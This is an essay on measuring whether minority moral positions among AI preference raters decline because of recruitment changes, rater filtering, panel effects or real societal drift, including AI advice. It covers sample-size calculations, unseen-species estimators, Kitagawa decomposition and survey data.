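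A change of contractor can look like a change of opinion. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of over 40,000 comparisons of AI answers. Raters from one contractor mostly called one answer clearly better, while raters from another more often saw little difference. The researchers suspect that the first contractor had trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the second group's prompts were easier.

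### A verdict can outlive its reasons

Suppose 15% of each of two cohorts think the cashier owes her sister an apology. Most of that group in the first cohort say she betrayed a confidence, while most in the second say apologizing keeps the peace. The verdict has survived, but few raters still give the original reason for it. A model trained on the second cohort would probably give different advice from one trained on the first when someone had betrayed a confidence but nobody was quarreling over it.

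The reasons people give for a moral position can shift a lot, as they did among opponents of the death penalty. Pew Research Center's *Continued Majority Support for Death Penalty* (2012) compares its 2011 survey with a 1991 Gallup survey. The share of opponents who said that killing is wrong fell from 41% to 27%, while the share who cited flaws in the justice system rose from 11% to 27%. A perfect court system would resolve the second objection but not the first.

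The moral objection hadn't lost supporters, though. Opponents grew from 18% of adults to 31%, so the share of adults who objected on moral grounds went from about 7% to 8%. The share who raised the other objection grew from 2% to 8%. A developer should therefore report a reason's share of the whole cohort as well as its share among people who reached the same verdict.

The comparison is also less reliable because Gallup and Pew asked the question and sorted the answers separately. In Gallup's surveys, "wrong to take a life" has been the top reason by a comfortable margin since 1991, whereas Pew found a tie.

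### How many raters a rare position needs

A random pool of 100 raters has about a 13% chance of missing a position that 2% of people hold. A developer needs 149 raters for a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds it. If none of 100 raters holds a position, the true share could be as high as about 3%. If three do, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

Showing that a position has declined takes many more raters. If its share is p₁ in one cohort and p₂ in the next, each cohort needs about

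n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent raters for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The factor 7.85 comes from those two percentages.

| Share in earlier cohort | Share in later cohort | Raters needed in each cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 250 |
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,350 |
| 3% | 2% | 3,800 |
| 3% | 1% | 770 |

If the raters' answers are correlated, these figures are effective sample sizes and the developer has to hire more people.

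With 300 raters in each cohort, a developer would miss a fall in a position's support from 10% to 7% about three times in four. The margin of error on the change would be about 4.5 percentage points, so an estimated fall of 3 points would be consistent with anything from a small rise to the loss of three quarters of the position's supporters. Failing to detect a decline with cohorts this small is therefore not evidence that the position survived.

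Testing many positions at once can produce false positives. If a developer tests 200 positions whose shares haven't changed, about ten will show a statistically significant change at the 5% level by chance. The developer should choose a few positions to test in advance, or test one overall figure, such as the average share of all the rare positions.

Positions can also seem to vanish because of how they got onto the list. Suppose each of 50 dilemmas has one position that 1% of people hold, and nobody ever changes their mind. A cohort of 100 will find about 32 of these positions. The next cohort of 100 will miss about 12 of those 32 but find about 12 of the 18 that the first cohort missed. A developer who followed only the original 32 would report that more than a third had disappeared. The procedure therefore checks for new positions as well as lost ones, and measures the starting shares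 with raters who didn't help to write the list.

Comparing raters by AI exposure requires even larger cohorts. If 90% of 1,350 raters have taken AI moral advice, only 135 haven't, and about four of those would hold a position with 3% support. The developer would have to recruit extra unexposed raters, and even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't show what caused it.

### Estimating what the sample missed

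Ecologists have a similar problem when estimating how many species they haven't caught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) credits Fisher, Corbet and Williams with showing that the rarest species in a sample contain information about the unseen ones. Efron and Thisted later applied the idea to Shakespeare, treating each different word as a species.

The most useful number is f₁, the count of species seen exactly once. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes a zoologist on an island who has observed n animals and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. The standard estimate is f₁/n, because any one of the n animals would be new to the rest only if its species appeared once, which is true of f₁ of them.

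Suppose 100 raters each give their main reason for a verdict on the cashier, and the sorters find 12 different reasons. Six of them account for 92 answers, two come from two people each, and four come from one person each. So f₁ is 4, and about 4% of people would give a reason that nobody in the cohort gave.

A formula from the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of missing reasons as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of reasons given exactly once and f₂ is the number given exactly twice. Here that is 16/4, so at least four more reasons probably exist. The true number could be much higher if many reasons have only a handful of supporters.

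Suppose a later cohort of 100 gives only eight reasons. If at least two people gave each reason, the estimated unseen share is zero, and the range of reasons has probably narrowed. If five of the eight reasons came from one person each, about 5% of people have a reason that the cohort missed, and the missed reasons may well include the ones that seem lost.

These estimates are rough because only four reasons appear once, so the true unseen share could be close to zero or nearly 10%. Reasons given once are also the most likely to be mistakes, such as a rater misreading the story. The method estimates only what is missing among people like the raters, so if the company recruits hardly any devout people, the estimate won't include reasons that only devout people give.

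The number of different reasons rises with the number of answers, so the developer needs to adjust for size when comparing cohorts. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) calls this relationship the species accumulation curve. To compare a cohort of 300 with one of 100, the developer can repeatedly draw 100 answers at random from the larger cohort and average the number of different reasons they contain.

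Interview researchers often use a simpler rule and stop at *saturation*, which *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* describes as the point where new data add little or no new information. That is too early to stop when looking for rare positions. If 2% of people hold a position that nobody has mentioned yet, there is a 67% chance that the next 20 interviews won't turn it up either. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* suggests going by how often people mention an idea, since the goal of most studies is to find the important ideas, not all of them. That is sensible for most interview studies, but it would lead a developer to ignore the minority positions it wants to follow.

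### Filters that remove dissenters before the count

All these counts come too late if the company has already removed the raters who disagree with the majority. Many quality checks score raters by how often they agree with other raters. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) gives the usual reasoning, that people who often disagree "may be confused or unreliable," but adds that frequent disagreement can also mean the task is subjective.

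For the Nvidia dataset, three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues kept only the three scores that agreed most. If even those differed by more than two points, they dropped the comparison because they judged it too subjective or thought raters had overlooked something. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the series, reports that similar steps removed 10% of tasks and raised measured agreement to 0.843, where 1 is perfect. Much of the newer dataset concerns science, code and foreign languages, where an outlying score may simply be wrong.

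The same filter would do much more damage to moral ratings. Suppose 20% of raters favor an apology, five raters judge each case, and everyone scores it either −2 or 2. At least three of the five always agree, so the three scores that remain are unanimous. Dissenters stay in the data only when they are the majority of the five, so their share drops from 20% to 5.8%. If support fell to 11% in a later cohort, the filtered share would be 1.1%. The data would show the position losing about 80% of its supporters, when it had lost 45%.

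Filters that remove whole raters can also exclude people for dissent rather than carelessness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers from their answers and other evidence. In one, 123 people judged the safety of conversations with chatbots, and 15% were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered questions about their work, and 19% were spammers.

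The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. When they removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters, and the filters often removed people who merely disagreed. In the survey of crowdworkers, the filters never classified raters more accurately than a rule that removed nobody.

Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat a single answer. In the running example, a spammer who clicks "no apology" every time without reading agrees with 89% of the rater pool, while a careful rater who favors an apology agrees with 11%. Filtering raters by how often they agree with others would therefore keep the spammer and drop the careful rater.

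Such a filter also becomes stricter as opinion converges. When 20% of raters favored an apology, the careful rater agreed with 20% of her colleagues. If that share falls in the next cohort, she might fail a fixed cutoff that she passed in the first, without having changed her mind. Developers should therefore count positions before applying any agreement filter. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using evidence that depends less on opinion, such as questions with known answers and the time a rater spends. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to compare results before and after filtering.

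Outsiders can seldom do this with existing datasets. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets but could use only two, mostly because the others had no available record of which raters were spammers. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used an AI model to check how 1,603 language technology papers described their rating tasks. The papers reported how raters were recruited for 90% of tasks, but released the instructions for only 34% and described training for 19%. They also often left out how disagreements were resolved.

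### Asking dissenters again

People sometimes change a moral answer even when nobody has tried to persuade them, as in the study by Keswani and colleagues of who should get a kidney. An earlier study of the same choice, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), repeated some pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their details so that people would be less likely to recognize the pairs. In the larger of the two experiments, the 52 participants departed from their own usual answer 12–14% of the time on three divisive pairs, but no more than 1% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Only five participants gave the same answer every time a pair was repeated.

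Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On each divisive pair, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients were closely matched by their own standards.

These slips make a rare position look more common and less durable than it is. Suppose 30 of 1,000 raters really blame the cashier's parents, nobody changes their mind, and each rater gives the opposite of her real view 1% of the time. About 39 people will blame the parents when first asked, nearly ten of them by accident. If the developer asks those 39 again, about 30 of them, or 75%, will repeat the answer. If raters slip 5% of the time, 77 people will blame the parents at first and only 38% of them will do so again.

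A developer should therefore compare the share who dissent again with the same figure for earlier cohorts, measured after the same interval, rather than with 100%. The random sample of other raters helps show whether people have become more careless in general. The number who dissent both times is also a better estimate of how many hold the position. In this example it is about 30 at either error rate.

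Few dissenters will be available. A cohort of 1,350 contains about 40 people who hold a position shared by 3% of raters. Even if all 40 returned, an estimate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Many won't return, judging by the study by Keswani and colleagues, in which only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions.

### Data that come close

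Nobody seems to have published a study that follows minority moral positions across rater cohorts and separates the raters by AI exposure. Keswani and colleagues tracked individuals, but only for up to two weeks and without measuring AI exposure. Surveys of the public cover longer periods.

Gallup has asked Americans every May since 2001 whether various behaviors are morally acceptable or morally wrong, according to its *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. The table shows the share who accept three unpopular ones. The figures for 2001 and 2025 come from Gallup, and those for 2026 come from Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026).

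| Behavior | 2001 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygamy | 7% | 21% | 19% |
| Married people having an affair | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Cloning humans | 7% | 8% | 9% |

Two of these minorities were about the same size after 25 years, and the third had roughly tripled. Rare moral positions can evidently last for decades, so it would be striking if many disappeared within a few years across a series of rater cohorts.

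Gallup's poll is too small to detect small changes from one year to the next. According to Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), the latest poll surveyed 1,001 adults and had a margin of error of four points. For a position that 7% of people hold, the margin would be about two points.

Support for a view can also stay steady overall while the mix of people who hold it changes. Acceptance of divorce went from 75% to 74% between 2025 and 2026, but it fell by 14 points among independents and rose by 12 among Republicans. Some of that is probably chance, because each group is only part of a small sample. The poll doesn't record people's reasons, and because it draws a new sample every year, it can't show whether the same people still dissent.

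The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972, interviewed some people repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. Researchers could use those interviews to measure how often people kept minority views before chatbots became common, and compare raters today against that baseline.

Developers keep recruiting new raters for similar work, which should make their datasets the best source for comparing cohorts, but the questions usually change along with the raters. For the general and science parts of the newer Nvidia dataset, the researchers took prompts from a different collection to avoid overlap with the previous dataset. The new prompts add variety for training, but they rule out a direct comparison of the two cohorts' answers.

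A developer would need to repeat only a small set of questions. If 1,350 raters spent three minutes on each of 20 dilemmas, the work would take 1,350 hours in total. At the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, each cohort would cost about $16,000, not counting the follow-up and any extra recruitment of unexposed raters.

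## Telling sampling bias from real change in society

Of the raters a company hired in 2024, 20% thought the cashier owed her sister an apology, compared with 11% of those it hired in 2026. Suppose both groups answered the same question and were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The company may have started hiring different people, or raters may be letting AI answer for them. AI advice may have changed the views of the raters alone or of the whole public, and society may also have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Any of these could produce the same ratings, so telling them apart requires other data.

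### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to the original 20% in other groups if only one explanation is true. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection.

| Explanation | Probability sample of the public | Raters without AI exposure | The 2024 raters, asked again in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company changed its recruitment | Stays at 20% | May rise or fall, because they are different people | Stay at 20% |
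| Raters use AI during the task | Stays at 20% | Fall if they also use AI for the task | Fall, but recover when they answer unaided |
| AI advice moved raters but not the public | Stays at 20% | Stay at 20% | Fall after they start taking advice |
| AI advice moved society | Falls | Stay near 20%, unless AI users influence them | Fall after they start taking advice |
| Other causes moved society | Falls | Fall | Fall if people changed their minds, but not if younger people replaced older ones |

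The public survey is the most informative check, because its result changes only if the public's moral views change. Comparing raters with people who haven't been exposed to AI moral advice helps to show whether AI caused that change. Asking the same raters again shows whether they changed their answers or the company hired different people.

Several explanations will often be true at once. If the public's figure has fallen to 15%, as in the running example, five points of the raters' nine-point fall are drift and the other four are bias.

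### Surveying the public alongside the raters

A developer who starts surveying the public in 2026 can measure today's bias, but not drift, unless somebody asked the public the same question in 2024. With surveys from both years, the calculation is

change in bias = raters' change − public's change = −9 − (−5) = −4 points

This estimate combines the random errors of four samples. With 1,000 people in each, its margin of error is about 4.6 points, so the developer couldn't rule out that the views of raters and the public had changed by the same amount. With 5,000 in each, about the size of Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, the margin is about two points. Weighting or correlated answers would widen these margins.

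The public should also answer in the same format as the raters, since people may judge more harshly when speaking to an interviewer than when answering on a screen. An online survey of the public can contain AI-written answers too. Even two perfect surveys would show only how much the public's views had changed, not why.

### Following the same people

Panels, which question the same people repeatedly, can show who changed their minds. But a changed answer isn't always a changed mind. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two simple models:

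active updating: answer = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer = personal baseline + temporary influences

In the active updating model, a new influence becomes part of a person's view, while in the settled dispositions model it wears off. Both models allow a person's answer to change between two interviews, so researchers need a third interview to tell the models apart. If a change was only temporary, the unusual answer is as likely to have been the first as the second, so about half the people who changed should repeat their second answer in the third interview.

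Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 items from the General Social Survey's repeated interviews between 2006 and 2014. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of those kept the new answer in the third. About 129 would have done so if every change had been temporary. That leaves evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

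The rate was similarly low for most items and never exceeded 5%. A lasting nine-point fall among the same raters would therefore be unusual compared with the years before chatbots, although the raters would be answering different questions.

Researchers can also use panels to tell persuasion from generational replacement. American opinion shifted considerably on gay marriage and legal marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found that many people had changed their minds about gay marriage, while the shift on marijuana came mostly from younger generations replacing older ones. If the shift on apologies looked like the one on marijuana, chatbots probably didn't change many adults' minds, though they could still have influenced people growing up.

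To study AI's role, the panel needs a record of each person's AI exposure before every interview. Researchers can then compare changes in moral views among people who started taking AI advice with changes among people who didn't. This removes any constant difference between the two groups, but not the bias that can arise because people choose when to start. For example, someone who is already losing patience with her family may turn to a chatbot for that reason.

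*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assignments had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on AI, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assignment. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were struggling may have used it more. A panel that recorded only raters' past exposure to AI moral advice would have the same ambiguity.

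Asking people directly whether AI advice changed their moral views may give biased answers. Graham and Coppock (2021) discuss a poll that asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. People often answer such questions by reporting how much they support someone, not how much their support has changed. Graham and Coppock got less biased estimates by asking what people would have thought if they had never learned the information.

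A developer could similarly ask raters what they would think of the cashier if they had never taken AI advice. But raters would need to know how the advice had changed their view. In the trolley experiments described earlier, people's guesses about the verdicts they would have given without advice still depended heavily on which advice they had read. I expect the question to work better for a fact that someone remembers learning than for a moral outlook absorbed over a year.

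### Assigning advice or abstinence at random

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to get AI advice. Most of the experiments described earlier assigned a particular message, which is a good way to test whether advice can change judgments. To estimate the effect of everyday advice, researchers would need to randomly vary people's access to ordinary chatbots.

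Researchers could offer a free chatbot subscription to a random half of a sample. Suppose 30% of that half ask a chatbot about a family quarrel, compared with 10% of the other half, and 18% support an apology, compared with 20% of the other half. The offer led an extra 20% of people to ask for advice and lowered support by two points. If the offer influenced views only through the advice, the advice lowered support among those extra people by 10 points (2/0.2). This estimate doesn't cover enthusiasts who would have asked a chatbot anyway, and they may react differently.

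Researchers can also block people's access to chatbots. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study of about two weeks. Participants use AI normally, then with a block they can bypass, then with a full block, and finally normally again. The study measures thinking, productivity and stress, but a researcher could add moral dilemmas.

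A short block would probably miss most of the effect, though, because people who stop using a chatbot don't fully return to the views they would have held if they had never used one. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, 72–81% of the shift in moral judgments remained after two weeks. If everyday advice fades at a similar rate and has lowered support for an apology by ten points, two weeks without a chatbot would restore only two or three of those points.

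Few people volunteer to stop, either. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025) reports that of 10.6 million users invited to an experiment on quitting Facebook, 673,388 clicked on the invitation and 43,249 enrolled and agreed to deactivate their accounts. The main analysis included 19,857, fewer than one in 500 of those invited, partly because it required a minimum level of use. Randomization makes the comparison among these people fair, but they may still differ from other users.

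### Splitting a change into parts

A developer can get further with the ratings themselves by separating changes in who the raters are from changes within each kind of rater. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955, for questions such as how much of the difference between two places' death rates comes from their different age distributions. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, give its two parts:

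composition part = sum over groups of (average rate × change in group's share)

within-group part = sum over groups of (average share × change in group's rate)

The averages are over the two dates. Suppose the developer divides the raters by age:

| Age group | Share of raters, 2024 | Favor an apology, 2024 | Share of raters, 2026 | Favor an apology, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and over | 50% | 28% | 25% | 20% |
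| Under 50 | 50% | 12% | 75% | 8% |
| All raters | 100% | 20% | 100% | 11% |

Average support is 24% in the older group and 10% in the younger one. The older group's share fell by 25 points and the younger group's rose by as much:

composition part = 24 × (−0.25) + 10 × 0.25 = −3.5 points

within-group part = 0.375 × (−8) + 0.625 × (−4) = −5.5 points

Changes in the raters' age mix account for 3.5 points of the nine-point fall, and changes within age groups account for the other 5.5. The public's age distribution barely changes in two years, so the 3.5 points are almost entirely a change in sampling bias. The 5.5 points could come from drift in the public's views, AI exposure, AI use during the task, or a recruitment change unrelated to age, such as hiring fewer devout people. Running the same calculation on the public would help detect drift, which should also appear within the public's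 age groups.

The split depends somewhat on the weights. Using each group's 2024 support instead of the average would make the composition part −4 points, and using its 2026 support would make it −3.

Dividing raters by AI exposure requires more care, because exposure may itself change their views. If exposure rises from 10% to 90% while support stays at 10% among exposed raters and 20% among unexposed ones, overall support falls from 19% to 11%. The formula attributes all eight points to composition. But the company may have hired the same kinds of people both times, and the fall may have happened because AI advice changed the minds of those who took it.

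Economists use a more general version called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after two 1973 papers on wage gaps. It uses regression, so it can include continuous variables such as exact age or hours of chatbot use. It gives the same result as Kitagawa's method if the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are all categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Oaxaca and Sierminska therefore object to the increasingly common label "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder", which suggests that the two methods are always the same. Kitagawa's method needs only group percentages, so a company could publish those and let outsiders check its calculation without releasing any individual's answers.

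### When being surveyed changes the answer

Repeated questioning can change what people say, an effect survey researchers call *panel conditioning*. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld noted in 1940 that repeated interviews can affect opinions and behavior, according to *Panel Conditioning*, a chapter in a survey methods handbook. Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argue that social scientists should worry about it more because it can make them misjudge whether and how much people have changed.

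Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021), in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, tested at Pew whether taking surveys changes how panelists answer later ones. After a November 2019 survey about news, a random 1,000 panelists got no more questions on the subject for months, while 10,855 others were invited to six more surveys about it. When both groups answered the same questions in August 2020, 57% of those asked less often said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of those asked more often. New recruits also reported discussing politics more often than existing panelists did (24% compared with 18%).

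Both gaps are fairly close to the raters' nine-point fall. Amaya and colleagues think the lower figures are probably more accurate, because people exaggerate less once they trust the researchers. They found no sign that being on the panel made people follow politics more, and they expect entrenched beliefs, such as those about God, to be less affected by panel membership than other answers.

Pew's panelists, however, take about two surveys a month on varied subjects, while a rater may judge hundreds of moral cases in that time. This practice could change how she judges them even if she never takes AI advice. To check, a company could copy Pew's experiment and randomly give some raters fewer moral cases.

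The usual remedy is a *refreshment sample*, a group of new people who answer alongside the existing panel members. If nobody has dropped out of the panel and both groups represent the same population, any difference in their answers comes from conditioning or chance. Dropout makes the comparison much weaker. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a small study of AI in museums, interviewed 23 people in 2023 and 19 of them in 2026. One of the strongest critics of AI had left by then, which may partly explain why resistance seemed to soften. The yearly interviews about AI may also have led participants to pay more attention to it.

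Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, works out how much a refreshment sample can reveal when dropout may depend on people's views. For yes-or-no questions, Okubo cites an earlier result that the effect of conditioning can be narrowed only to a range as wide as the dropout rate. Suppose 15% of new raters favor an apology, and so do 11% of the 800 veterans who remain from an original 1,000. The figure for all 1,000 veterans would be 8.8% if the 200 missing raters would all now say no, and 28.8% if they would all say yes. The effect of two years' rating is therefore between −6.2 and +13.8 points. Conditioning could account for at most about two thirds of the nine-point fall, and possibly none of it. It could even have raised support and so hidden a larger fall. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about who left, or better records of why they left.

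### Latter-day Saints and AI advice

Surveys of members of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints raise many of these problems. The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS leaders have warned against treating A.I. like God. Are members listening?* (2026) reports on 1,797 responses that researchers at Brigham Young University-Idaho and the University of Southern California collected from US members in 2025 and 2026. The share who thought it was appropriate to take AI advice on personal ethical dilemmas rose from about a quarter to 42%, even though church leaders had warned that AI can't provide independent moral guidance.

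Recruitment also changed between the years. The polling firm Centiment surveyed members each fall, but in 2025 BYU-Idaho students also ran a snowball survey, in which participants typically recruit people they know.

The student survey is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If acceptance among Centiment's respondents was 42% in both years and the students supplied half of the 2025 responses, only 8% of the students' participants could have accepted AI advice for the combined figure to be 25%. If the students supplied less than about 40% of the responses, even zero acceptance among their participants wouldn't have lowered the figure that far. The student survey may even have hidden some of the rise, because people whom BYU-Idaho students know are probably younger and more active in the church than most members, and the members who embraced AI most fully tended to be both.

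Comparing only the two Centiment surveys would not rule out sampling bias, because they could also have reached different kinds of members. Baby boomers make up much of the group that avoids AI altogether, so the noticeable drop in that group between the surveys could mean that the second survey reached fewer boomers. A Kitagawa decomposition by age and church activity would show how much of the rise came from a change in who answered.

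IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026) reports that the share of church members who approved of studying the gospel with AI fell from 72% in 2025 to 67% in 2026, while the share willing to discuss their personal worthiness with a chatbot rose from 17% to 29%. Views on using AI to write church talks hardly changed. If the 2026 sample had simply contained more AI enthusiasts, acceptance should have risen on most questions. The uneven pattern is therefore some evidence that attitudes toward AI advice really changed, though recruitment may also have contributed.

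Even if attitudes have really changed, we still don't know how many members ask chatbots about ethical dilemmas. IBTimes UK notes the same gap for conversations about worthiness. We also don't know whether AI has changed members' moral views. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the same members, ask them about moral cases, and record the advice they took. But if acceptance can rise this fast where religious leaders discourage it, a developer shouldn't assume that AI exposure measured in one rater cohort still applies to the next.

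### What these comparisons can't separate

People who have never used AI are getting harder to find. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. A random sample of 1,000 adults would have included about 500 people who had never used one in 2024, but only 280 now. The margin of error on their support for an apology would have grown from about 3.5 to 4.7 points. If only 5% of adults had never used one, it would be about 11 points. Many people who have used an AI tool have never asked it for moral advice, so the group unexposed to AI moral advice is larger, but it will presumably shrink too.

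As more people start using chatbots, the remaining non-users also become less typical of the population, which can look like a change of opinion. Suppose half of non-users are traditional people, 30% of whom favor an apology, and only 10% of the other half favor one, so overall support is 20%. If everyone in the less traditional half starts using chatbots, support among the remaining non-users rises to 30%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A researcher who used non-users to estimate what society would think without AI would wrongly conclude that it had become much more favorable to apologies.

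Non-users absorb AI views from users in conversation, so AI can change the moral views of both groups. Researchers who compare the two groups can then mistake a change caused by AI for one with other causes. They could instead compare communities with more and less AI use, but communities that adopt AI early may differ in other ways too.

Steady trends pose a problem that more data can't solve. Opinion can change because people grow older (an *age* effect), because something affects everyone at the same time (a *period* effect), or because generations differ (a *cohort* effect). A person's age is always the current year minus her birth year. For any number k, therefore,

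k × age − k × current year + k × birth year = 0

Survey data alone can't separate steady trends due to age, calendar year and birth year, because a person's age and the calendar year determine their birth year. A researcher can add k to the yearly effect of age, subtract k from that of calendar year and add k to that of birth year, and the model will fit equally well. If everyone's support for an apology falls by one point a year, a researcher can't tell from the data whether people are changing as they age or society is changing around them without assuming something about how generations differ. A sudden drop at every age in the same year would be easier to interpret, because people age gradually. But the use of AI advice has spread over several years, so its effects may look more like a steady trend.

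Rater pools have the same problem, with experience in place of age and year of hiring in place of birth year. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, proves that data from a panel with staggered recruitment can't identify the linear trend in conditioning. Suppose support for apologies starts at 20% in every cohort of raters and falls by one point with each year of work. Rating may be wearing down their support. Or support may be falling by a point a year across society, while the company unknowingly recruits people who are more favorable to apologies, relative to the population, each year. Assuming that every cohort comes from the same unchanged pool of people would distinguish these explanations, but a developer who suspects sampling bias can't justify that assumption.

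The schedule of work can help a little in telling the two apart. The US government's Current Population Survey interviews households for four months, pauses for eight, and returns for another four. According to Okubo, researchers can use such a gap to distinguish a steady effect per interview from a steady effect per month, as long as recruitment meets certain conditions. A company could give some raters a few months off for the same reason. If their views stop changing during the break and start changing again when they return, the work is a more likely cause than a change in society.

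### What would count as a real change?

Even complete data would not settle what counts as a real change. Suppose researchers know everything about 100 people who, after asking a chatbot, gave up the view that the cashier owes an apology. A year later, 60 still reject that view. When they reread the conversation, 50 of the 100 endorse the reason they changed their minds. Twenty would have changed their minds without the chatbot, perhaps after talking to a friend. The number of real changes is 60 if a real change is one that lasts, 50 if it is one that people endorse, and 20 if it is one they would have made without AI.

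Counting only lasting changes as real would exclude passing moods, but it would still include successful manipulation. How long a change lasts can also depend on the question asked. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the chatbot's influence on how immoral people found an act was still present after two weeks, but its overall effect on how severely they wanted to punish the act had disappeared. It isn't obvious which answer better represents their moral view.

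Counting only the changes people endorse gives them more say, but they may have learned the standards they judge by from a chatbot too. This is part of the dispute over when a changed preference should still count. Counting only changes that would have happened without AI excludes manipulation, but it also excludes someone who sensibly revised her verdict after learning from a chatbot that the supervisor in the case had skipped a required warning.

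Panels can measure how long a change lasts, interviews can record whether people endorse it, and experiments can estimate how often it would have happened anyway. But these methods don't determine which number the ratings should reflect. A developer who only wants to know what adults think today would count all 100 people under their current view, including the 40 who will have gone back to their old one by next year.
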